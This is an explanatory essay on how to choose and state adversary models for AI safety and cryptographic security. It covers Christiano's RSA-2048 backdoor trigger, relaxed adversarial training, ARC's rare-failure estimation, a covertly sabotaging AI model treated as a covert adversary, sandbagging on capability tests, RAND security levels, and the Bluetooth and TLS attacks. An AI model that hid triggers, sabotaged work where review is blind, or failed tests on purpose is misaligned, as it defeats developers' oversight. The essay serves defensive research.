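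Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms for AI agents, thinks that alignment researchers are too reluctant to rule out failure stories by assumption. He traces this to machine learning, where researchers by default assume nothing about the function a model has to learn. For an AI agent, that function describes its surroundings, so researchers with this habit won't even assume that a powerful oversight body exists. Holtman's design has three safety interlocks that help overseers by making the agent less clever in specific ways. He concedes that one can always invent a very unlikely story in which the design fails. He responds by assuming that the agent's harmful mispredictions are rare and supporting that assumption with simulations and experiments.

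Christiano's method allows new assumptions, but Holtman's assumption that mispredictions are rare changes the standard. Strategy-stealing is a claim about the world that would rule out certain failure stories entirely. Holtman's assumption leaves failure stories possible and accepts the remaining risk, so it suits a developer who can measure and tolerate that risk.

### The best worst case and an acceptable one

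Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, thinks most such assumptions make a problem impossible to solve. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other if every possible pattern in the data is equally likely.

Suppose a program has learned from labelled photographs and must now label three new ones "cat" or "dog". There are eight possible sets of correct labels. If nothing connects the new photographs to the old ones, any set of guesses is entirely right in one of the eight cases, entirely wrong in another, and gets 1.5 labels right on average. All sets of guesses therefore tie for the best worst-case result, but none is acceptable because that result is zero correct labels.

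Commenters on Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst drew this distinction in general terms. Let f(θ, x) be the quality of option θ in circumstances x. The lowest value can never exceed the average:

min f(θ, x) ≤ E[f(θ, x)], with both taken over x

An option that is good enough in the worst case is also good enough on average, but the reverse need not be true. Finding an acceptable option is therefore at least as hard under a worst-case standard as under an average-case one. The best option can be easier to identify under a worst-case standard, because one especially bad case may settle the comparison without the researcher having to weigh all the others. This advantage may be all that theorists mean when they say that worst cases are easier to think about.

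One reply to Steinhardt is to choose a goal that is achievable even in the worst case. In prediction, a common choice is low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of some fixed set of strategies. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 advisers and follows one at random each time, favouring those with good records. If she weights them suitably, she can expect to make fewer than 1,900 more mistakes than the best adviser over a million yes-or-no predictions, whatever sequence of outcomes an adversary has fixed in advance. This guarantee holds even if all the advisers are bad, though her predictions will then be bad too.

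Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour similarly lowers the target. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops his ideas, counts both honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting as acceptable. A model could mislabel all three photographs and still pass, as long as it wasn't deceiving anyone. Nobody has shown that this target is reachable, although *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* reports formal guarantees for a narrow objective of accepting correction. Steinhardt himself expects assumptions based on experiments to remain useful all the way to very advanced AI.

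### A failure that no test can trigger

Adversarial training is a natural way to pursue acceptable behaviour in every case. An adversary looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model to behave well on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried this on a filter meant to block any text in which someone gets injured, and gave human attackers a software tool to help them find the filter's mistakes. Steinhardt expected full robustness to be impossible with available techniques, even against a fairly restricted attacker, but thought the project would teach researchers something.

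Christiano devised an example in which adversarial training fails even if the adversary understands the model perfectly. The model behaves badly if an input contains two whole numbers greater than one whose product is RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published.

If the number were 77, a tester who had read the code would type in 7 and 11 and see the bad behaviour at once. With RSA-2048, the model still needs only one multiplication to check a candidate pair, but the tester doesn't know which pair to type. Billions of tests would find nothing wrong. The difficulty of factoring, which protected the honest user in Rabin's scheme, here hides the model's misalignment from the tester. If someone publishes the factors years later, the model will misbehave when it encounters them.

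The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, including some that nobody knows can be satisfied. For example, a model's trigger might be any text whose hash, under a standard function called SHA-512, consists entirely of zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it, so an adversary would fail even if it only had to prove that the trigger was possible.

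One commenter suggested letting the adversary make small changes inside the model. The adversary could change "if someone factors RSA-2048, misbehave" to "misbehave", which would expose the problem. But this might also reject a well-behaved model that contains a part for predicting what a hostile opponent will do. A complicated circuit could also hide the instruction. In general, working out whether two circuits do the same thing takes a great deal of computation, and exposing a well-hidden instruction might require very large changes.

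A long run of clean tests would still be reassuring if the model's use resembled its testing. Suppose each step carries the same unknown chance of bad behaviour, independently of the others, and every chance is equally likely at the start. After m clean steps in training, the probability of at least one failure in the next n steps is

n / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean steps, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million. The formula is also nearly right for a model that cannot distinguish training from use and misbehaves at random, at the rate most likely to let it survive training and then misbehave. It doesn't apply to the RSA-2048 model, whose behaviour changes when the factors appear.

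### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's response, called relaxed adversarial training, is to make the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe an input that would trigger bad behaviour, rather than produce one. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".

He wants two things from these descriptions. If the model would behave badly on any of them, the adversary must be able to find such a description easily. It must also be feasible for a model to behave well on all of them, so the rules have to exclude descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass.

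*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this exclusion with probabilities. An overseer estimates how likely the described situation is to arise and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does:

penalty = Pr[situation arises] × Pr[unacceptable behaviour, given the situation]

The adversary looks for the description with the largest product of the two probabilities, and developers train the model to reduce that product. If the overseer estimates a 30% chance that the factors will turn up while the model is in use and a 99% chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is about 0.3. A situation with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising produces almost no penalty, however badly the model would behave in it.

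The second probability is hard to estimate because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can produce. The overseer has to inspect the model's internal workings instead, with tools that a deceptive model cannot fool. The approach also needs an adversary that can find convincing descriptions of real problems, and it must be reasonably easy to train some model that the overseer can recognise as safe.

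The adversary and the overseer are versions of the model with extra help, including help from people, so if the model is misaligned, they may be too. The essay suggests inspecting the model with an older copy that developers already trust. If the older copy finds a problem, developers can search their saved copies for the point where the problem began, halving the range each time, and retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved copies, this takes about ten checks. The plan fails if the model can become good enough at deception between inspections to fool the older copy.

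### ARC's work up to 2026

ARC is now trying to supply the missing estimate. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One program looks for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, and developers train the model to produce catastrophic outputs less often. Both steps require an estimate of how often catastrophes occur, and random samples are of little use when they are very rare.

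Knowledge of the model's structure can make it easier to estimate the chance of a rare failure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the chance of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million samples.

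ARC hopes to automate this. It conjectures that, for any network design, some "mechanistic" method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N, so the mechanistic method's error must be no larger than that. The explanation might be as long as the network itself, and no person would need to understand it.

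ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, a rough analysis puts its average output at 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling suggests an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2¹⁰⁰ unless it had an explanation for why the other inputs should also give 1. This rule suits the RSA-2048 model because the model's good behaviour on ordinary inputs is no evidence about what it does when given the factors.

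In a June 2026 overview, ARC made an exception for data about the outside world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so the estimator has to learn this from samples. ARC considers that safe because nothing has optimised the world to mislead the developers, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to them.

The overview also addresses hidden instructions. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a model in this way, ARC's analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record the model's structure as it forms. As in Christiano's original method, a failure story led to a change in the proposal. The change limits what ARC could promise, because the revised approach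 would not cover a finished model from a developer who had kept no such record.

So far, the results concern much simpler systems. *Low probability estimation*, by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes earlier work which found that methods that look inside a model beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, and has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that explaining anything interesting would require solving the very hard problem of how to divide an explanation's limited capacity among a network's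 many features. A later reply says that the plan has become more concrete and no longer seems to require solving that problem.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the group is betting that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals by then. The 10% is lower than his 2021 estimate, but the task is also harder, because ARC would need a method that works on real models before a deadline. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no current approach has better than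 even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Even if ARC succeeds, preventing one of Christiano's original failure stories will take further work. He says ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over. Developers would instead use it to estimate how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. It would not rise if investigators would fail to notice the takeover, much as convincing enough fake camera footage would satisfy the raters. Christiano thinks good estimates of this kind would provide most of what developers need, but he calls the approach far from bulletproof.

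## Choosing a realistic adversary and naming it

ARC's research may take years, and developers are releasing models in the meantime. A realistic-adversary standard is easier for developers to meet, but to apply it they have to describe the adversaries they expect in enough detail to tell whether a defence would stop those adversaries.

Suppose a company wants to keep a criminal gang from stealing a model's weights. It should write down what the gang wants, what it knows about the defences, what access it starts with, how skilled its members are, how much they can spend, how many times they can try, and what they would lose if caught. Any of these can change whether a defence is good enough. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably keep out a gang that can try once, but not one that can try 200 times. A gang that has bribed an administrator may not need to break in.

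Shoup's game leaves out the last item, the penalty for being caught, so an adversary who guesses wrong loses nothing. Cryptographers used this penalty when they studied dishonest participants in a joint calculation.

### Semi-honest, covert and malicious parties

In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate something from their private data without showing the data to each other. For example, two companies could find out which pays its engineers more without revealing any salaries. The adversary is one of the participants, who knows the procedure and has a role in it, much like an AI model working inside the company that built it.

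Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds of dishonest participant. A semi-honest party follows every instruction but tries to learn extra from the messages it receives. This model suits partners who mostly trust each other but worry about leaks. A malicious party may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, considered security against semi-honest parties too weak for many settings, and security against malicious ones excessive and inefficient. They placed a third kind between the two, the covert party, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy.

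Cryptographers define cheating by imagining a trusted outsider who collects everyone's data, does the calculation and hands out the results. A party cheats if it achieves something that would be impossible with such an outsider, such as learning another company's salaries.

The obvious definition of a covert party, one whose messages look just like an honest party's, is too narrow if security is required only against covert parties. Suppose the procedure includes a coin toss, and a dishonest party makes heads come up twice as often as tails. Its messages differ from an honest party's, so it falls outside the definition, but nobody can catch it because a single head proves nothing. The definition would also exclude a party that steals everyone's data in every run and accepts a one-in-a-million risk of exposure.

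A procedure also can't guarantee a fixed chance, such as 50%, of catching every party that cheats. If a party cheats in only 1% of runs, the others have at most a 1% chance of catching it in any given run.

Aumann and Lindell therefore tied the chance of detection to the amount of cheating. If a party's strategy could succeed in cheating with probability p, the others must detect it with probability at least ε × p, where ε, the deterrence factor, lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a party that cheats in 1% of runs faces at least a 0.5% chance of exposure per run. The procedure itself must identify the cheater and never accuse an honest party.

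This guarantee covers every efficient adversary, including a malicious one that doesn't care about exposure. Such an adversary may still steal the data, but it runs the same risk of detection as any other. The realistic assumption comes in only when someone later decides that this risk is high enough to deter the parties they are dealing with.

### When cheating stops paying

Whether a party benefits from cheating also depends on what it keeps if the others catch it. Aumann and Lindell give several versions of their definition. In one, a cheating party always gets the other parties' data, and they detect the cheating with probability ε. In a stronger version, a cheating party that is caught learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare this difference to whether a bank robber may keep the money after being arrested.

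Let G be the value of cheating successfully and L the penalty for being caught. If a caught cheat learns nothing, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − ε)G − εL

which is negative when ε is greater than G / (G + L). If a caught cheat keeps the data, the expected gain is G − εL, and ε must be greater than G / L. The table shows the deterrence factor at which cheating stops paying when the stolen data are worth $100,000.

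| Penalty | Caught cheat learns nothing | Caught cheat keeps the data |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 67% | Cheating always pays |
| $150,000 | 40% | 67% |
| $900,000 | 10% | 11% |

A large penalty deters cheating even if the chance of detection is modest. When the penalty is small, deterrence depends on preventing the cheater from profiting. This calculation assumes a party that knows the odds and cares only about its average gain, so a gambler or a desperate company might cheat anyway.

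Aumann and Lindell also showed how to set the level of deterrence. They started from Andrew Yao's well-known procedure, in which one company prepares a scrambled version of the calculation and the other runs it. Yao's procedure is secure only against semi-honest parties, because a dishonest company could scramble a different calculation, such as one that reveals the other's salaries. In the new version, the first company prepares ℓ scrambled copies. The second picks all but one at random, has the first company unscramble them, checks them, and runs the remaining copy. If one copy is bad, it escapes inspection with probability 1/ℓ.

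A further safeguard splits each bit of input into m random shares, which stops the first company from learning the second's data by tampering with how it enters them. Together, the two safeguards give

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Setting both numbers to 3 gives ε = 1/2, and setting both to 10 gives about 0.9. The amount of data that the companies exchange grows roughly in proportion to ℓ. In the best comparable procedure for malicious parties at the time, it grew in proportion to a number that had to be at least 680 for a reasonable error rate, though its designers conjectured that 160 might be enough. Accepting an even chance of catching a cheat therefore avoided most of the data exchange. Goyal, Mohassel and Smith extended the approach to larger groups in *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*.

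### Is a secretive AI model a covert adversary?

A misaligned model that misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught has the motives of a covert party. Suppose such a model writes code for its developers, who inspect a random tenth of its work. If they recognise every act of sabotage they inspect, then ε = 0.1. They then have a 96% chance of catching the model at least once if it sabotages 30 pieces of code.

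But that calculation assumes a perfect inspection. Aumann and Lindell's companies can unscramble a copy and see for certain whether it is correct. A reviewer who finds a security hole can't be sure it was deliberate. Reviewers may also miss some kinds of hole. If the model can identify those kinds, it will use them, and the deterrence factor will be zero however much code the developers inspect.

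It is also unclear how much a model loses by being caught. A company caught cheating may lose its reputation. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but whether this deters the model depends on its goals, which they don't know. A model that expects to be replaced next month anyway may have little to lose. And if the harm is irreversible, catching the model afterwards comes too late to repair it.

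Although the model may behave like a covert party, its developers cannot yet offer the guarantee that the term implies. If they say the model will behave because they might catch it misbehaving, they are assuming something about what it wants. Aumann and Lindell designed their definition to avoid that kind of assumption.

When developers can state exactly what they want to prevent, they may be able to assume the worst instead. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentCrypt* for AI agents that handle private records. They assume that an adversary may control everything an agent writes, but cannot bypass a separate program that encrypts each record for the people allowed to read it. In one of their examples, an agent confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and sends the wrong salary to a manager, who cannot decrypt it. In tests, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%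 of 914 scenarios, and the data stayed private in all of them. The method works because there is a definite answer to who may read each record, whereas there is often no definite answer to whether code is good.

### Five sizes of attacker

The research organisation RAND (2024) published a widely used description of realistic adversaries who might steal model weights. It sorts operations into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) and matches each with a security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop operations up to OC3.

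| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
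| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The numbers matter more than the names, which RAND treats only as examples. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. If a method scored above 1 for some category, defences against it went into the matching security level. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the first three categories but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave out defences against those eight.

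A single scale cannot capture every difference between attackers. An insider usually has far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against each takes a similar investment. The defences themselves differ, and SL3 includes both sets.

Each score also covers only a single operation. According to RAND, the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence stopped 95% of them and ten were aimed at the same company, there would be a 40% chance that at least one succeeded.

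*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the ideas behind AI models, which people can give away in conversation. It describes what it would take to protect a given secret from a given attacker, but doesn't tell companies which attackers to prepare for, so a company might choose SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its ideas.

### Which attackers developers prepare for

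AI developers choose a realistic adversary in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers prepare for stronger adversaries as their models become more capable.

| What the model can do | Whom the developer should guard against |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams |
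| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Sabotage important work, if it is widely trusted and has access to sensitive systems | The model itself |
| Automate the work of top AI researchers | Groups backed by top-tier states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the model itself |

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. In earlier policies, it had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others didn't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions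 on.

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND defines SL4 as security that stops most standard operations by leading states, but not their top-priority ones. A state might well make such a model a top priority, in which case SL4 would be too low for the adversaries Anthropic has named. The company does plan research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also says that developers bound by a credible safety regime needn't treat each other as threats, so its list of adversaries depends partly on whether such a regime exists.

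The European Union leaves more of the choice to developers. Under its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models should state which threat actors their security is meant to stop. The list has to include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code doesn't name state attackers, so a developer could leave them out by arguing that it doesn't expect them.

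### Arguing that the model isn't capable enough

A developer can argue that its model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards, instead of showing that the safeguards would stop an adversary. This is called an inability argument. The developer claims that the harm requires a certain ability, that the model fails tests of this ability, and that a real adversary couldn't get much more out of the model than the testers did. If all three claims are true, nobody needs to know whether the safeguards work or what the model's goals are.

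The claim about testers needs its own adversary model. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy to require tests that matched the effort it expected from potential adversaries. At the same time, it reviewed its first year under the previous version and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or taking several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). Those tests had simulated an adversary less competent than many ordinary users, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result.

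OpenAI simulated a much stronger adversary in 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its researchers used the company's own advanced training methods to fine-tune the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that fell below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. OpenAI called this a worst-case estimate, but it covered only attackers with the training methods of 2025. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so later attackers can apply better methods to the same model.

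It is harder to argue that an adversary lacks the ability to cause harm when the adversary is the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case against catastrophic sabotage by claiming that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that the models may be more capable than Anthropic believes, that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. These problems are connected, because a model that is good at acting covertly could also fail a test on purpose. Anthropic therefore also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm.

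An inability argument also stops working once the model's successors acquire the ability. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models instead of relying only on such judgements.

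### What a named adversary makes possible

The main advantage of a realistic standard is that developers can meet it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the two lowest security levels largely match existing good practice, and that a company could probably reach the third without changing its basic structure. A company that accepted only perfect security might see no reason to take these steps, even though they would stop many thieves.

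Naming the adversary also shows what defending against it would require. At the two highest levels, companies may have to restrict researchers' travel and communication, vet staff as governments do, and work in isolated, shielded buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities built for SL5, with limited connectivity, fixed software, and one-way data links. Even then, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, say only that such security could "plausibly" stop a top-priority state operation. A company can weigh these burdens against the damage a theft would do.

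Outsiders can also compare a named adversary with real ones. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. This suggests that the small teams on Anthropic's list exist, though we don't know how many others escaped notice.

A developer can also recruit people to play the adversary. Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways around its safeguards, and it set itself the goal of finding such weaknesses at least as well as the hundreds of participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, based on a comparison with the public's findings on its biological weapons filters. The company hopes eventually to stay ahead of large teams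 working for states, but it cannot recruit those teams for a comparison.

### How the description can mislead

A list of adversaries can be wrong from the start. RAND warns that its own estimates may be too low, because most of the advanced state attacks known to the experts it interviewed never became public. Judging an attack by its price can also mislead. A way into a company's web browsers may cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that has already developed one for another operation can reuse it for very little.

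Even an accurate list goes out of date. In 2024, RAND defined attackers by their number of people, weeks and dollars, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the same definitions in 2026. By then, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic had built a model that could automatically find severe software vulnerabilities. With such a model, one person with $1,000 might manage an attack that used to take a team of professionals. That person would still fit the definition of an amateur, but a company that had prepared only for amateurs would be exposed.

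SC Media also reports that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". One reason was that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The revision shows that a developer can correct its assumptions when it has evidence, but here the evidence was an incident, and waiting for an incident would be too late if the harm were catastrophic.

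Developers also have an interest in leaving out adversaries they cannot stop. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next, more capable models. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard.

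Anthropic justified the change by saying that it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. These reasons are plausible for that threat, but RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and its SL3 requires protection against them, including senior researchers. A company that adopts Anthropic's exclusion therefore cannot claim to meet SL3, even if it could stop every crime syndicate.

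The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic chose its adversaries to fit its defences. But outsiders can raise the question only because the company published both the list and the change. If it had promised only "strong security", it could have stopped defending against insiders without anyone being able to tell.

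## Checking that the adversary model matches the real system

A developer can identify the right adversary and still describe the system wrongly. A security proof applies to a mathematical model, in which the adversary has only the moves that the model allows. If the real system allows other moves, an attacker can break it without contradicting the proof. Jon's message to a cryptography mailing list, *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, compares this to fitting an unpickable lock in a glass door, because a burglar may be able to see enough through the glass to copy the key.

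### A missing coordinate in Bluetooth

When a phone and a car connect by Bluetooth for the first time, they have to agree on a secret key by radio, where strangers can listen and interfere. They start with a method called elliptic curve Diffie-Hellman. An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + ax + b

for fixed a and b, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. A simple rule adds two points to give a third, so a device can multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. Both devices know a starting point P. The phone picks a secret number s and sends sP, and the car picks t and sends tP. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at stP, whose x-coordinate becomes the key. Cryptographers believe that an eavesdropper who sees only sP and tP cannot feasibly work out stP.

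Someone who can intercept the messages might still send each device a different point and so share one key with the phone and another with the car. In numeric comparison mode, each device therefore displays a six-digit number calculated from the points and fresh random values. The owner presses OK if the two numbers match. The designers wanted an interceptor to have only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

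In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, Lindell (2009) gave what he called a rigorous proof that this mode is secure, under stated assumptions about its cryptographic functions. He treated each point as a single object, so the six digits in his version depend on the whole of both points, whereas in the real protocol they depend only on the x-coordinates.

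Nine years later, Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, described an attack that uses this difference. The attacker leaves both x-coordinates alone and changes both y-coordinates to 0. To see the effect with small numbers and ordinary arithmetic, take the curve y² = x³ − 3x + 7 and suppose the phone sends the point (3, 5). The attacker changes it to (3, 0), which lies on a different curve, y² = x³ − 3x − 18. The addition rule never uses the last term of the equation, so the car carries on without noticing. The attack then works as follows:

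1. Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the "point at infinity", which plays the part of zero.
2. The car multiplies (3, 0) by its secret number. It gets the point at infinity if that number is even, and (3, 0) if it is odd. The phone does the same with the altered point that it received from the car.
3. If both secret numbers are even, both devices get the point at infinity. Popular implementations write this as (0, 0), so both devices use the key 0, which the attacker knows.
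4. The six-digit numbers still match because the x-coordinates haven't changed, and the owner presses OK.

A quarter of the time, both secret numbers are even; otherwise, the pairing fails. An attacker who also intercepts a later message can work out which result the first device got, guess the second device's result, and succeed half the time. Koblitz and Menezes note that the two displays in Lindell's version would have differed with probability 0.999999, so the owner would almost certainly have noticed.

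A device can prevent the attack by checking that the point it receives satisfies the curve's equation. The Bluetooth specification listed this check as one of three optional precautions, and none of the implementations that Biham and Neumann tested included it. Most manufacturers chose another of the three, changing the device's secret number regularly. That helps against an older attack that recovers the number over many pairings, but the new attack needs only one.

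Even a proof with the correct six digits would have covered only part of Bluetooth. Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, point out that earlier analyses, including Lindell's, often considered one pairing method at a time. In the Method Confusion attack, the attacker gets the two devices to use different pairing methods.

### Proofs and attacks on SSL/TLS

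SSL and its successor TLS are the protocols that encrypt web traffic. Koblitz and Menezes describe a cycle in the protocols' history, in which researchers proved a model secure, attackers used a detail the model had left out, and designers then changed both the protocol and the model.

The attacks concern a method called cipher block chaining (CBC), which cuts a message into blocks and combines each with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

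C₂ = E(P₂ ⊕ C₁)

Here P₂ is a block of text, C₁ is the previous encrypted block, E is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The first block has no block before it, so it needs a starting value. The sender also attaches a tag that only someone with the key can calculate, and pads the message to fill the last block.

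In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that attaching an authentication tag to a message and then encrypting both, as TLS 1.0 did, is secure if the encryption uses CBC. He said that practical implementations at the time were safe. But his model had no padding and gave each message a new random starting value, whereas TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous message as the starting value.

Canvel and colleagues exploited the padding in 2003. A receiver checked the padding before the tag, and an attacker could find out which check had failed, perhaps by timing the reply. In CBC, flipping a bit in one encrypted block flips the same bit in the text of the next block. The attacker puts the block it wants to read at the end of a message and tries all 256 possible changes to the last byte of the block before it. When the padding passes, the attacker knows what the altered byte of text must be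 and can work out the original without the key. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson later wrote that Krawczyk's proof was mathematically correct but that his model didn't accurately describe SSL/TLS in practice.

Under TLS 1.1, published in 2006, receivers were supposed to keep processing a message after finding bad padding and reject it only when the authentication tag failed. Bad padding still took slightly longer to process, but the designers thought the difference was too small to exploit.

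In 2011, Duong and Rizzo attacked the starting values of TLS 1.0. Suppose an attacker can make a victim's browser encrypt chosen text and wants to test a guess, G, about the earlier block P₂. The next starting value, V, is already visible, so the attacker submits V ⊕ C₁ ⊕ G. The two Vs cancel, and the browser calculates

E(V ⊕ V ⊕ C₁ ⊕ G) = E(C₁ ⊕ G)

which equals C₂ only if the guess is right. In Krawczyk's model, the attacker couldn't have prepared this text because V would have been random and unknown.

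In 2011, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved TLS 1.1's encryption secure under a new definition. They warned that the proof might not apply if an attacker could tell one kind of rejection from another. In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson told them apart by measuring the timing difference that the designers had dismissed. They said their attack did not contradict the 2011 proof but limited how far it applied in practice. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC encryption in 2018.

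### What cryptographers concluded

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof approach was of limited relevance to cryptography and often led to confusing and misleading papers. They want to replace the word "proof" with "argument", and they want people to keep studying and attacking a system after someone has published a proof. They also want designers to keep safety margins, meaning checks that a proof doesn't seem to need. Their example is a later protocol by Krawczyk, who dropped a check on public keys because his proof appeared to work without it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the protocol were open to the attack that the check was meant to stop.

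Herley and van Oorschot, whom Koblitz and Menezes quote, call it a common error to speak of mathematical guarantees as if they were properties of real systems. Gutmann (2017) makes the same point in the mailing-list discussion about the glass door. The designer chooses the model, but the attacker can attack in ways it doesn't cover. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes a case where a proof would have established nothing about the system. A developer had a formula that was supposed to express the security of his operating system, and the post's author showed him on a blackboard that every function satisfies it.

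In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called Koblitz and Menezes "utterly wrong". He argued that the behaviour that harms a system is almost always of a type its designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide and the adversary's is what counts. Designers should therefore make assumptions only about the adversary's computing ability, not its strategy. He thinks they should define their goals and assumptions clearly, then prove that the system meets the goals if the assumptions hold.

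The TLS attacks show that a model also has to specify what the adversary can see. Krawczyk assumed a capable attacker who couldn't tell why the receiver had rejected a message.

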